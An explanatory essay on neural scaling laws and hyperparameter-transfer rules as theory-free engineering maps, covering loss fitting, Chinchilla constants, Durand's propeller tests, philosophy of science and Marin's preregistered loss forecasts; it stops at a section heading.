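# Scaling laws and hyperparameter-transfer rules as theory-free maps of neural network design

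## Training runs, their settings and power laws

Scaling laws and hyperparameter-transfer rules help engineers design large neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Engineers have to decide how many parameters a network should have, how much data to train it on, and how to set the controls of the training process, called hyperparameters. A scaling law is a formula that engineers fit to many small training runs and use to predict how well a larger network will perform. A hyperparameter-transfer rule uses the settings found on a small network, where engineers can try many values, to choose the settings for a large one, where they can't. Both are maps in the sense that they link design choices to results. Most of them are based on measurement and have no accepted explanation, although maximal-update parameterization, one of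 the best-known transfer rules, was derived from a mathematical limit.

### Loss, size, data and compute

Most of the evidence comes from language models. A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and at each position it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next, averaged over held-out text, which is text not used in training. It is measured in nats per token, and lower is better. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so a model that guessed uniformly would have a loss of ln 50,257, or about 10.8. A loss of 2.5 means that the geometric mean of the probabilities assigned to the correct tokens is about one in twelve.

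Training lowers the loss in small steps. At each step the program draws a batch of text and computes the loss on it and the gradient, the direction in parameter space that would raise the loss fastest. It then moves all the parameters slightly in the opposite direction. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) gives the basic rule as θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t)), where θ is the parameters, L is the loss on the batch and η is the step size. A training run carries out this process once, from start to finish, with a single choice of model size, data, settings and random seed. *Does Step Law Transfer to Small-Scale Language Models?* (2026) uses "sweep" to mean a set of runs over a grid of settings.

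Three quantities describe how big a run is. The first, N, is the number of parameters. In a transformer, the network design behind most current language models, N follows from the network's depth and width. Depth is the number of layers, and width is the length of the list of numbers that each layer passes to the next. Kaplan and colleagues give N ≈ 12 × depth × width², so 48 layers of width 1,600 have about 1.5 billion parameters, and six layers of width 4,288 have about 1.3 billion. Their count leaves out the embedding, the table that turns tokens into lists of numbers. Other researchers include it, and *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out that two of the best-known scaling studies differ on whether to count it.

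D is the number of training tokens, and C is the training compute in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each one an addition or multiplication. For a dense transformer, which uses every parameter to process every token, C is roughly 6ND. A forward pass takes about 2N operations per token, one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. Computing the gradient takes about twice as many, 4N, which brings the total to about 6N per token. A model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰ = 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs.

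That is a small run by current standards. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume a chip that peaks at 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs per second, reaches 15 to 35 percent of that speed in training, and rents for $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. At 25 percent of peak speed, one such chip would finish the run in about 135 hours, for $200 to $400.

The estimate leaves out the computation for attention, the mechanism by which a transformer relates the tokens in a passage to one another. By Kaplan and colleagues' operation count, the ratio of the omitted computation to the main part is the passage length divided by twelve times the model's width. This is a negligible 5 percent for 1,024 tokens and a width of 1,600, but a third for 8,192 tokens and a width of 2,048. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained on passages of about 8,000 tokens in *ArchSpace*,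 so they measured model size in training FLOPs per token rather than in parameters.

### The settings of a run

A hyperparameter is a setting that the engineer chooses, rather than one learned in training. The most important is usually the learning rate, the η in the update rule. If the loss were a parabola in one parameter, L = ½λθ², each step would multiply the distance from the minimum by (1 − ηλ). A tiny η would make progress very slow, while an η above 2/λ would make each step overshoot by more than the one before, and the run would diverge. In a real network, the curvature λ differs from one direction to another and changes during training, so engineers find good learning rates mostly by trying them.

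Batch size is the amount of text in each step. Kaplan and colleagues mostly used batches of 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens each, or about 524,000 tokens. With batches that size, the 20-billion-token run above would take about 38,000 steps. A small batch gives a noisy estimate of the gradient, while a very large one gives a clean estimate but uses up the data in too few steps. *Predictable Scaling Laws of Optimal Hyperparameters for LLM Continued Pre-training* (2026) reports both effects in an 8-billion-parameter model, which did worse with batches of 256 and 1,600 than with a size in between.

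The learning rate also varies within a run. During warmup, it rises gradually from near zero over the first steps, because large updates can destabilize a network whose parameters are still random. Kaplan and colleagues warmed up over 3,000 steps and then lowered the rate to zero along a cosine curve. Weight decay shrinks the parameters by a small fraction at every step, which keeps them from growing without limit.

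The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. Lavie and colleagues describe AdamW as a very common default in large-scale training. It averages the gradient over recent steps, divides each parameter's step by the typical recent size of that parameter's gradients, and applies weight decay separately. Several recent projects, including one by Wang and colleagues, use a newer optimizer, Muon, to train most of the network.

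These choices, along with the architecture and the data, make up a recipe. Some parts of a recipe stay the same as models grow, and others change by rule. A scaling ladder is a series of runs of increasing size under one recipe. Engineers fit a scaling law to the results of these runs.

### Power laws

A power law is a relation of the form y = a·x^(−b). Each time x grows tenfold, y is multiplied by 10^(−b), whatever the starting value of x. With an exponent b of 0.05, y falls by about 11 percent, and with 0.3 it falls by about half. Kaplan and colleagues found an exponent of 0.050 for loss against compute. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), the best learning rate fell with model size with an exponent of 0.308, across models of 50 to 400 million parameters.

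Halving y requires multiplying x by 2^(1/b), as Zhao and Ren (2026) derive in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*. This factor is about ten for an exponent of 0.3 and about a million for an exponent of 0.05.

Taking logarithms turns the formula into log y = log a − b·log x, the equation of a straight line with slope −b. Researchers plot such data with both axes logarithmic so that a power law appears as a straight line and they can read the exponent off its slope.

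Loss cannot keep falling toward zero as a pure power law would, because text is never fully predictable. Most scaling laws for loss therefore add a constant, L = E + a·x^(−b). E is the irreducible loss, the part that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. *Fast and Simplex* (2025) gives the usual interpretation, that E is the entropy of natural text, or the uncertainty about the next token that no model could remove. In practice, E is estimated by fitting the curve, along with a and b.

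The constant bends the line. Take E = 2, a smallest run whose loss is 1 above that floor, and an exponent of 0.3:

| Compute, relative to the smallest run | Loss above the floor | Total loss | Apparent exponent over the last tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 3.000 | – |
| 10 | 0.501 | 2.501 | 0.079 |
| 100 | 0.251 | 2.251 | 0.046 |
| 1,000 | 0.126 | 2.126 | 0.025 |
| 10,000 | 0.063 | 2.063 | 0.013 |

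On logarithmic axes, the loss above the floor is a straight line, while the total loss curves and levels off at 2. Over a short range, the curve can look like a straight line with a small exponent. Exponents from fits with a constant are therefore not comparable to those from fits without one, such as Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.050.

### Describing, interpolating, extrapolating

Researchers put a fitted curve to three different uses, and success at one is weak evidence of success at another.

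The least demanding use of a scaling law is to describe the runs it was fitted to. Wang and colleagues trained models of two open designs, Qwen3.5 and OLMo3, at five compute budgets from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOPs, and swept learning rate and batch size at each budget. Their formula, with sixteen fitted constants, missed the measured losses by an average of 0.25 percent for one design and 0.27 percent for the other. That is a good fit, but they had used these same losses to set the constants.

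Interpolation means predicting held-out runs inside the range. One could fit the curve to every budget except 10¹⁹, four in all, and test it on the 10¹⁹ runs. This would detect overfitting to noise, but a formula with the right shape over the range would pass even if it were wrong outside it.

A company planning a large model needs to extrapolate, which means using the curve beyond the runs that produced it. *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* (2022) found that the constants that fit the data best are generally not the ones that extrapolate best, and argued for judging scaling laws by their extrapolation error. Some recent laws have very small extrapolation errors. Wang and colleagues fixed their constants and then trained four more models at two to ten times the largest budget on the ladder, and all the predictions were within 0.5 percent of the measured loss. In particle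 physics, *Predict before you train* (2026) describes a law that predicted five later runs to within 0.7 percent, at up to 113 times the largest compute in the fit.

Predictions can also be off for runs that differ from the fitted ones in something other than compute. Wang and colleagues also trained 1-billion-parameter models on about 150 billion tokens. By the 6ND estimate, each run took around 9 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, no more than the largest of the four runs that their laws had predicted well. But these runs had at least 130 tokens per parameter, compared with 10 to 14 in the longest ladder runs at that model size, and they used a different warmup. The law for Qwen3.5 overpredicted the loss in all eleven runs, by about 1 percent on average.

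An error of one percent is about as large as the whole difference in loss between the best and worst of those eleven runs, which varied only in learning rate and batch size. The run with the lowest predicted loss had the highest actual loss, even though its prediction was off by just 0.07 percent. A law can therefore predict loss accurately and still be a poor guide to choosing settings.

Errors also grow with the distance extrapolated. If the fitted exponent is wrong by 0.01, the predicted loss above the floor is off by 2 percent after one tenfold increase in scale and by 10 percent after four. The floor itself, the irreducible loss E, is even harder to estimate. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted the same kind of law several times, each time to a fresh sample of 128 runs at each of four sizes between 4 and 34 million parameters. The curves agreed near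 the data but diverged farther out, and the estimates of E varied widely. Far enough out, the power-law term nearly vanishes, so a comparison of two designs rests mostly on their unreliable estimates of E.

### Why small runs have to stand in for large ones

Engineers accept these risks because large runs take too much compute to repeat in search of a better learning rate. If parameters and data grow in step, compute grows with the square of model size, and Lourie and colleagues calculate that a single run at 1 billion parameters uses as much compute as 65,536 runs at 4 million. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that the largest training run of known size, for Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs, some four million times as much as the worked example above.

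For the 8-billion-parameter model in *Predictable Scaling Laws of Optimal Hyperparameters for LLM Continued Pre-training*, even a modest grid search of nine full-size runs would have taken 1.02 × 10²² FLOPs. Choosing the settings from models of 100 and 500 million parameters took 92 percent less compute. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) likewise reports estimating the learning rate and batch size of an 80-billion-parameter model from models of about 5 and 10 billion parameters.

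The small runs are still expensive in total. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, but only about $500 million of that on the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for scaling experiments, other research and synthetic data.

All this spending rests on the assumption that small and large runs lie on the same curve. The assumption has often held for loss, but it has held less well for particular tasks. Larger models do worse than smaller ones on some tasks, while on others the score stays near chance over a wide range of sizes and then climbs steeply. Zhao (2026) observes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a scaling law may summarize behavior without giving a complete causal mechanism. In that case, the formula doesn't show where it stops holding. It remains to explain why maps with so few variables worked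 as well as they did, and where they stopped working.

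## What a theory-free map is

A theory-free map, as the term is used here, is a rule that links design settings to performance. People believe it because of measured runs, but nobody has an accepted explanation of why it holds. An explanation here means a derivation from premises that researchers have independent reason to believe. Such premises let people work out when the rule should hold.

Whether a map is theory-free depends on what researchers understand at the time. If they agreed on why loss falls as a power of compute, scaling laws would no longer be theory-free, even if their formulas and constants stayed the same. Researchers have proposed competing explanations, but none seems to be generally accepted yet, so scaling laws still count as theory-free.

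### Four places where theory can enter

For small swings, a pendulum's period is 2π√(l/g), where l is its length and g is the strength of gravity. Mechanics supplies every part of this formula: the variables (length and gravity matter, the weight of the bob doesn't), the form of the equation, and the constant 2π. It also gives a reason to expect the formula to work for a pendulum longer than any yet built.

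An engineer who knows no mechanics can find a formula for the period by timing pendulums of different lengths. She plots period against length on logarithmic axes, finds a straight line with a slope of about 0.5, and writes the period as 2.0 × √l, in seconds and meters. Her formula is as good as the physicist's anywhere on Earth. On the Moon it still gives 2.0 seconds for a one-meter pendulum, but the actual period is 4.9 seconds. She never varied gravity, so her constant includes its effect, and she could not have learned from her measurements that the formula would fail there.

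Four questions apply to any map: where do its variables, its form and its constants come from, and why do people trust it outside the tested range? The answer may be theory for some of these and measurement for others. A scaling law for loss has fitted constants and a form chosen mainly because it fits, but the usual interpretation of its constant term as the entropy of text comes from information theory. Maximal-update parameterization is a hard case for the definition because the form of the rule is derived from theory and only the best base settings are measured.

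### Forty-eight propellers

Engineers used such maps long before neural networks. Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer turned historian of technology, made one case famous in *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990). In 1917 aircraft designers had no comprehensive theory of the propeller, so William Durand and Everett Lesley, two engineers at Stanford University, tested model propellers in a wind tunnel. Vincenti calls this method parameter variation. Engineers systematically change the features of a design, measure the results and use the record where they lack a theory.

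Durand, in *Experimental Research on Air Propellers*, varied five design features and built a model propeller for every combination. The first was pitch, the distance a propeller would advance in one turn if it moved through the air like a screw through wood, which he set at 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9 times the diameter. The pitch was either uniform or varied along the blade. The blades were narrow or wide, had nearly straight or curved outlines, and had a flat or a cambered driving face. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 48 models, each three feet across and shaped by hand from sugar pine. In every run the experimenters recorded the wind speed, revolutions, thrust, torque and air density.

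Efficiency rose with pitch, and flat-faced blades were markedly more efficient than cambered ones. Durand also used a little propeller theory in designing the grid. For the models with varying pitch, he followed a method from Stefan Drzewiecki that sets every part of the blade at the same angle to the oncoming air. These propellers were generally a little less efficient than those with uniform pitch.

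To apply the results to full-sized propellers, Durand needed dimensional analysis, which uses the units of quantities to restrict how they can combine. He listed about fifteen things that might affect thrust, from the shape of the hub to the speed of sound. Even two values of each would give 32,768 combinations. But if the model and the full-sized propeller have the same shape and finish, and if we neglect the air's viscosity, its compressibility and the bending of the blades, only four remain: the air density ρ, the diameter d, the speed of advance v and the revolutions per second n.

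Thrust has the same units as ρd²v², so dividing the one by the other gives a pure number, and a pure number can depend only on other pure numbers. These four quantities yield just one, v/(nd), the distance the propeller advances per turn measured in diameters. Therefore

thrust = ρd²v² × f(v/(nd)),

where f is an unknown function that differs from one propeller shape to another. Fifteen variables have shrunk to one, and a single measured curve per shape is enough. Shen, Davis and colleagues (2014), in *Dimensional Analysis and Its Applications in Statistics*, list this kind of reduction among the method's main advantages.

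Durand's worked example is an eight-foot propeller with the shape of model No. 1, turning 1,200 times a minute at 72 miles an hour and an altitude of 3,000 feet. Its v/(nd) is 0.66, so he read the coefficients for that value off the charts and got a thrust of 347 pounds and an efficiency of 74 percent.

So even the propeller tests relied on a little theory. Bhaskar and Nigam, in *Qualitative Physics Using Dimensional Analysis*, point out that the method requires knowing which variables are relevant, though not explicit knowledge of the laws that govern a device. If Durand had left out an important variable, the algebra would not have revealed the omission.

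Durand acknowledged gaps in the method. A one-third-scale model would need three times the wind speed to match the effects of viscosity. An exact scale model would also have smaller bumps than the original, so a model can't match both its shape and its smoothness. Durand concluded that the method had to be justified by experience. Four propellers of the same shape, from 30 to 48 inches across, had already given substantially the same curves, though the 36-inch one came out slightly high, apparently because its shape was slightly off. Durand and Lesley later compared flight measurements with the wind-tunnel results in *Comparison of Tests on Air Propellers in Flight* (1926).

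| Where theory can enter | Propeller charts | Scaling laws for loss |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of variables | Mechanics and dimensional analysis | Quantities that engineers can count and pay for |
| Form of the equation | None for f, only a curve through the measurements | A power law plus a constant, chosen because it fits |
| Constants | Measured | Fitted |
| Reason to trust extrapolation | An argument from similarity, checked against experience | Earlier predictions that came true |

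Dimensional analysis is little help in fitting scaling laws because parameter and token counts are pure numbers, with no units to restrict how a formula can combine them.

For propellers, some of the explanation came after the measurements. *Analysis of W. F. Durand's and E. P. Lesley's propeller tests* used the test data to look for the mechanism of propeller action, and found that slipstream speed plotted against blade-tip speed, with flight speed as the unit, follows a straight line under flight conditions. Vincenti did not conclude that engineers can do without theory, and in *The Experimental Assessment of Engineering Theory as a Tool for Design* (2001) he describes research engineers using experiment and theory together, partly to find out how well a theory serves for design.

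### Phenomenological laws, black boxes and interventions

Philosophers of science call a law phenomenological if it describes what happens but not the mechanism behind it. Nancy Cartwright, the best-known defender of such laws, argued in the 1980s that they are true of real objects in a way that the fundamental laws used to explain them are not. *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, by Termine, Ratti and Facchini, draws four features of phenomenological models from Cartwright and others: modelers start from measurements, put them into a convenient mathematical form, adjust that form until it fits, and use it to predict rather than explain.

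A scaling law fits this description well, but a phenomenological law can also have an explanation. Ohm's law, that current is proportional to voltage, describes a regularity without mentioning a mechanism, yet physicists can explain it from the behavior of electrons in metals. It is therefore phenomenological but not theory-free, because "phenomenological" describes a law's content and "theory-free" describes people's grounds for believing it.

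The statistician Leo Breiman also distinguished two cultures of statistical modeling in 2001. Members of one assume a model of how nature produced the data and estimate its parameters. Members of the other treat the mechanism as unknown and judge an algorithm by how well it predicts. Engineers judge scaling laws in the second way. But although the network is a black box, the scaling law that predicts its loss has only a handful of constants, and anyone can work out what it predicts if the number of parameters doubles. Engineers also test scaling laws by extrapolation, whereas people in machine learning mostly hold out data of the same kind as the training data, which tests interpolation.

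James Woodward's account of causation, from the early 2000s, sets another standard. He counts a relation between two quantities as causal if it would still hold, at least over some range, when someone intervened to change the first. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't cause one. Scaling ladders meet this standard fairly well, because engineers set the size and data of every run themselves. A curve fitted to models published by different companies would be weaker evidence of causation, since a company that trains larger models may also have better data.

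However, a ladder can support the claim that a scaling law holds only for changes in run size within one recipe. It doesn't show what happens when the recipe changes too, as it did in Wang and colleagues' eleven longer runs.

The label "theory-free" is also problematic on Woodward's account, because there a relation that stays stable under intervention is explanatory. Such a relation can explain why one model has a lower loss than another, for example that the first has more parameters and would have had a higher loss with fewer. So "no accepted explanation" has to mean that nobody can explain the relation, even though the relation itself explains differences in loss.

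### A lookup table and a derived formula

Suppose two teams predict the loss of models trained with 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOPs. One team uses a table of results from models it trained at closely spaced compute budgets. The other uses a formula it derived from premises about data and training. Both teams' predictions are off by an average of 0.3 percent throughout the range. An engineer who only trains models in this range has no reason to prefer either method.

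Then somebody asks about a run of 10²² FLOPs. The first team's table has no entry there, so the team has to add an assumption, perhaps that the latest trend continues. The second team can calculate an answer from its derivation. This is a small advantage by itself, because any fitted curve also gives a number at 10²², and the derivation may contain a false premise that makes no difference below 10²⁰. The larger advantage is that the second team knows which conditions its formula depends on. If one premise is that the model sees each token only once, the team knows before paying for a run that repeats its data that the formula may not hold, while the first team would find out only after its prediction failed.

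If the second team saw the table first and adjusted its premises until its formula matched, the match is poor evidence for the premises.

A fitted scaling law falls between the two. If a curve with three constants closely fits fifty measured losses, those runs very probably follow a real regularity, since most sets of fifty numbers would not fit so simple a curve. But the engineers still have no list of the conditions under which that regularity holds.

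Durand's charts complicate the contrast, because they were lookup tables and he still used them for propellers much larger than his models. He could do that because propeller size entered the charts only through v/(nd). The charts were no help for blade shapes he had not tested or for values of v/(nd) beyond the end of a curve.

### The argument from success

Scaling laws and transfer rules look like strong evidence that engineering can succeed without theory. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

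1. Engineers used these maps to choose the size, data and settings of large networks.
2. The maps predicted well, including for runs larger than any in the fit.
3. The networks turned out better than they would have without the maps.
4. At the time, nobody had an accepted explanation of why the maps held.
5. Theory did not enter by another route, through the variables, the form, the constants or the reason to trust extrapolation.
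6. So engineering can succeed without theory.

Engineers use these maps, which predict loss well but work less consistently for choosing settings and for predicting performance on particular tasks. It is harder to show that the maps are the reason networks turn out well. If the loss is nearly flat around the best learning rate, a mediocre rule and an excellent one produce similar networks, so a good network is weak evidence for the rule. A fair test would compare the rule's settings with those an experienced engineer would have guessed.

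The fourth premise is true of scaling laws for loss but doubtful for maximal-update parameterization. That rule therefore can't support the argument, even though it is one of the more impressive successes.

The fifth premise is the weak one, because even the propeller charts don't satisfy it. A defender of the argument can drop it and conclude, more modestly, that engineering can succeed without an accepted explanation of why its rules hold. That is still a substantial claim, and many people would have expected it to be false for machines this expensive.

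### Is any inference from data free of theory?

Andrews (2025), in *The Immortal Science of ML*, gives a reason to think the fifth premise can never be true. Induction goes from observed cases to unobserved ones, and philosophers since Hume have held that observations alone never justify it. Machine learning is a formal method of induction, so it too requires assumptions that the data don't supply. Andrews counts any domain knowledge or prior conception of the subject as theory. The no-free-lunch theorems of learning theory support the same conclusion. They show that no algorithm does better than any other when averaged over all possible learning problems with equal weight. An algorithm can do better only if the problems people actually meet have some structure that suits it.

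Andrews also has the practical worry that people who think they have no assumptions don't check them. In genetics, for example, researchers often compress measurements of thousands of genes into a two-dimensional picture and look for groups of cells in it. Tara Chari and Lior Pachter tried such a procedure on data whose shape they already knew. The picture lost the shape and showed groupings that weren't in the data. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structure, is a contrasting example. Its designers gave it evolutionary information about related proteins and penalized it in training for violating the geometry of chemical bonds.

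Termine and colleagues cite Andrews among the philosophers they argue against. They use "theory" more narrowly, to mean knowledge of the scientific field in which someone applies a model. They agree that scientists need that knowledge to use a model, but argue that engineers don't need it to build one. Someone who writes down the standard equations for an epidemic has to know about infection and recovery, but an engineer whose network finds signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans could retrain it to find arthritis in knee scans without learning anything about knees. Termine and colleagues grant that AlphaFold's designers drew heavily on biology, and that training data reflect the theories of whoever collected and labeled them. They claim only that builders can get accurate models without consulting the field's theories.

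Part of this dispute is about what "theory" means. The same network design works for images of brains and knees because neighboring pixels are related in most images. Relying on this relationship is a theoretical assumption in Andrews's sense of the word, but engineering in the narrower sense.

Both papers are about using neural networks to study scientific subjects such as proteins or brains. Research on scaling laws studies the networks themselves, using ordinary curve fitting, so much of the reply to Andrews doesn't apply to it. Termine and colleagues set statistical learning theory aside because it isn't part of biology or medicine, but it is the relevant domain theory when networks are the subject. Their argument also depends on automation, whereas people who fit scaling laws choose the variables and the equation by hand. Their comparison with phenomenological models applies much better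 to scaling laws.

Andrews's argument about induction applies fully to scaling laws. No number of runs below 10²⁰ FLOPs can prove what happens at 10²², so somebody has to assume that the curve continues. But Newtonian mechanics and the engineer with the stopwatch rely on the same kind of assumption, so the argument can't separate maps that have an explanation from maps that don't. It refutes the claim that scaling laws involve no assumptions, but not the more modest conclusion. Andrews also denies that inferences lie on a scale from more theoretical to more empirical. The four-part test doesn't need such a scale, since it depends on where the assumptions came from and not on how much theory there is.

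An engineer can usefully borrow Chari and Pachter's check by generating artificial losses from a formula with known constants, adding as much noise as there is between real runs, and seeing whether the fitting procedure recovers the exponent and the irreducible loss. If it doesn't, its estimates from real runs are not very trustworthy, even if the line looks straight.

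## Power laws fitted to training loss

Scaling laws for loss have the best record of any theory-free map of neural networks, and they are short enough to write out in full. The most widely used one predicts loss from the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D, using five fitted constants.

### From learning curves to a formula in N and D

For *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Joel Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese search company Baidu trained networks for machine translation, language modeling, image classification and speech recognition. They used larger and larger shares of each dataset and looked for the best model size at each step. In all four fields the error fell roughly as a power of the amount of data, with exponents mostly between 0.07 and 0.35, while most existing theory had implied 0.5 or 1. Halving the error takes four times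 as much data with an exponent of 0.5, but about 20,000 times as much with 0.07. Better architectures lowered the curve without making it noticeably steeper.

Kaplan and colleagues studied language models over a much wider range, from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and from 22 million tokens to 23 billion. When data was plentiful, the loss fell with model size with an exponent of 0.076, so a model ten times as large had a 16 percent lower loss. When the model was large enough, the loss fell with data with an exponent of 0.095, or 20 percent for ten times as much. They combined the two relations in one formula,

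L(N, D) = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^(α_D),

where N_c, D_c, α_N and α_D are fitted constants. With unlimited data the second term vanishes, and what remains is the power law in N. The formula has no floor, so the predicted loss goes to zero as N and D grow.

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a simpler formula in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

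People usually call DeepMind's formula, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, the Chinchilla law, after the model introduced in the same paper. E is the irreducible loss, A/N^α is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from having limited data. The formula draws a little on theory, since statisticians have long split a model's error into a part that no model can avoid, a part due to the model's limited capacity and a part due to limited data. But this split doesn't explain why the last two parts should be power laws. The DeepMind team also disagreed with Kaplan and colleagues about how large a model to train on a given budget, a dispute that involves much more than the choice of formula.

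### Fitting the five constants

The fit starts from a table with one row per run, listing N, D and the final loss on held-out text. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues built such a table, SK-Grid, from 134 training runs for *Skaling* (2026). The models had 134 million to 4.9 billion parameters and were trained on 316 million to 316 billion tokens. The team set each run's learning rate and batch size with a published rule, because a badly tuned run would make its model size look worse than it is.

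For any trial values of the five constants, the formula predicts a loss for each row. The residual is the logarithm of the predicted loss minus the logarithm of the measured loss. Using logarithms makes the residual a relative error, so a residual of 0.01 is an error of about 1 percent whether the loss is 2 or 4.

The next step is to turn all the residuals into a single score. The standard choice, as Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) explain in *Ambiguous Fits*, is the Huber loss with a threshold δ of 0.001. For a residual z it equals

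- ½z², if |z| is at most δ
- δ(|z| − ½δ), if |z| is larger.

A run that is off by 1 percent counts 76 times as much as one that is off by 0.05 percent under the Huber loss, compared with 400 times as much under squared error. A few outlying runs therefore have less influence on the fitted curve. Real fits often miss by a few tenths of a percent, so many of the residuals fall in the range where the Huber loss is linear.

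The engineer then has to find the constants that minimize the average Huber loss, which I'll call the fitting score to distinguish it from the language models' loss.

No formula gives the minimum of this score, and the score has more than one local minimum, so an optimizer that only moves downhill can stop at the wrong one. The usual remedy is to start the optimizer from many points. The original Chinchilla grid has five values of log E, six each of log A and log B, and five each of α and β, which makes 4,500 starting points. From each one, the engineer runs L-BFGS, an algorithm that estimates the score's curvature from recent gradients and uses it to choose the next step. The result with the lowest score becomes the scaling law. Mlodozeniec and Frei point out that the ranges and spacing of this grid are entirely heuristic.

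### A worked prediction

Videau and colleagues' fit of the Chinchilla law to SK-Grid gave E = 1.75, A = 500, α = 0.34, B = 710 and β = 0.31. Take the model from the first section, with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens. N^0.34 is 10^(9 × 0.34), or about 1,148, so the size term is 500/1,148 = 0.436. D^0.31 is about 1,561, so the data term is 710/1,561 = 0.455. Adding the floor gives a predicted loss of 2.64. The second column repeats the calculation for ten times the parameters and ten times the data:

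| | 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | 10 billion parameters, 200 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Compute (6ND), in FLOPs | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 1.2 × 10²² |
| Irreducible loss | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| Size term | 0.436 | 0.199 |
| Data term | 0.455 | 0.223 |
| Predicted loss | 2.64 | 2.17 |

Increasing compute a hundredfold lowers the predicted loss by 0.47 nats, which raises the typical probability of the correct token from about 7 percent to 11 percent. Unlimited compute would lower the predicted loss by only a further 0.42 nats.

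These constants are rounded enough to affect the predicted loss. If α were 0.345 instead of 0.34, the size term for the smaller model would fall by about a tenth, or 0.04 nats. That is 1.6 percent of the loss, more than the error of some of the forecasts below. Reproducing a fit therefore requires more digits than papers usually print.

### Forecasts fixed in advance

A forecast made before a run finishes is much better evidence for a scaling law than a close fit to old runs, and researchers have now made several such forecasts.

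The best-known forecast of this kind is in OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report of 2023. OpenAI fitted a power law in compute plus a constant to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, it used the fit to predict the model's final loss on a body of internal code, without using partial results from the run. The actual loss was very close to the prediction, but OpenAI didn't publish the compute or a numerical error, so outsiders can't measure the forecast's accuracy.

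Marin, a project that trains language models in public, has made forecasts that outsiders can check. The models in its 2026 Delphi suite were trained with one recipe at compute budgets from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOPs. Marin reports that a scaling law fitted to the smaller models predicted the final loss of the largest one to within 0.2 percent. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, the largest model has just under 25 billion parameters and was trained on about 628 billion tokens.

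*Meta Models* (Li and Liu, 2026) describes the suite as 81 runs of up to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs and seven larger ones: three at 10²¹, three at 10²² and one at 10²³. The 10²³ run used about 330 times as much compute as the largest single run in the fit. The Marin team's forecast missed by 0.0182 nats on average over the seven larger runs. Its 0.2 percent error on the 10²³ run is less than 0.006 nats for any loss below 3, so the forecast seems to have been more accurate for that run than for the other six on average. Errors normally grow with the distance of extrapolation, so the 0.2 percent was probably partly luck.

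Marin's next forecast was for a mixture-of-experts model, a network that sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. It had 129 billion parameters, with 16 billion active for any one token, and used about as much compute as the largest Delphi run. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) reports that the model's loss came within 1 percent of the preregistered prediction.

The Hero Run, Marin's largest so far, is a harder test. The model has 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, and the plan was to train it on 18 trillion tokens. Counting only active parameters, that is about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, 25 times Delphi's largest run. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) records that the team again published its prediction early, this time for the final score on Paloma, a benchmark that measures loss on text from many sources.

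The official law for this run was fitted to only four smaller runs. Li and Liu give its form as L = 1.5 + A·C^(−α), with A and α fitted separately at each stage of training so it can predict the loss partway through as well as at the end. The team assumed the floor of 1.5 and did not fit it.

On 25 August 2026, when the Hero Run was 3.84 percent complete, Li and Liu froze a rival forecast from TabPFN, a general-purpose neural network for predicting missing entries in tables. They scored it and the official law on the next 14 checkpoints, which took the run to 14.61 percent. The official law's average error was 0.0576 nats and TabPFN's was 0.0216. But TabPFN's forecast used five measurements from the Hero Run, and the official law used none. When Li and Liu gave TabPFN only the smaller runs, its average error was 0.0788 nats, worse than the official law's. They also settled the scoring rules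 only after the first two results had come in.

The loss at the last of these checkpoints was 2.25, so the official law's average error was about 2.6 percent. Hall wrote in early September that the run was lining up with the team's predictions, which is true if a 2.6 percent error counts as agreement. That error is more than ten times the error for Delphi's largest run.

*Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) reports that the run finished pretraining on 5 November 2026. The 14 checkpoints cover only the first seventh of the run, so they are weak evidence about either forecast of the final loss. TabPFN forecast a final loss of 2.031, with a 90 percent interval from 1.850 to 2.455. That interval is too wide to be much use, since its upper end is higher than the loss the run had already reached in September. Dial's chart also marks an update to the data mix, a second data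 phase and two increases in the length of the training passages. Unless the smaller runs went through the same changes, an error in the forecast final loss could come from those changes as easily as from the curve.

### Many curves through the same runs

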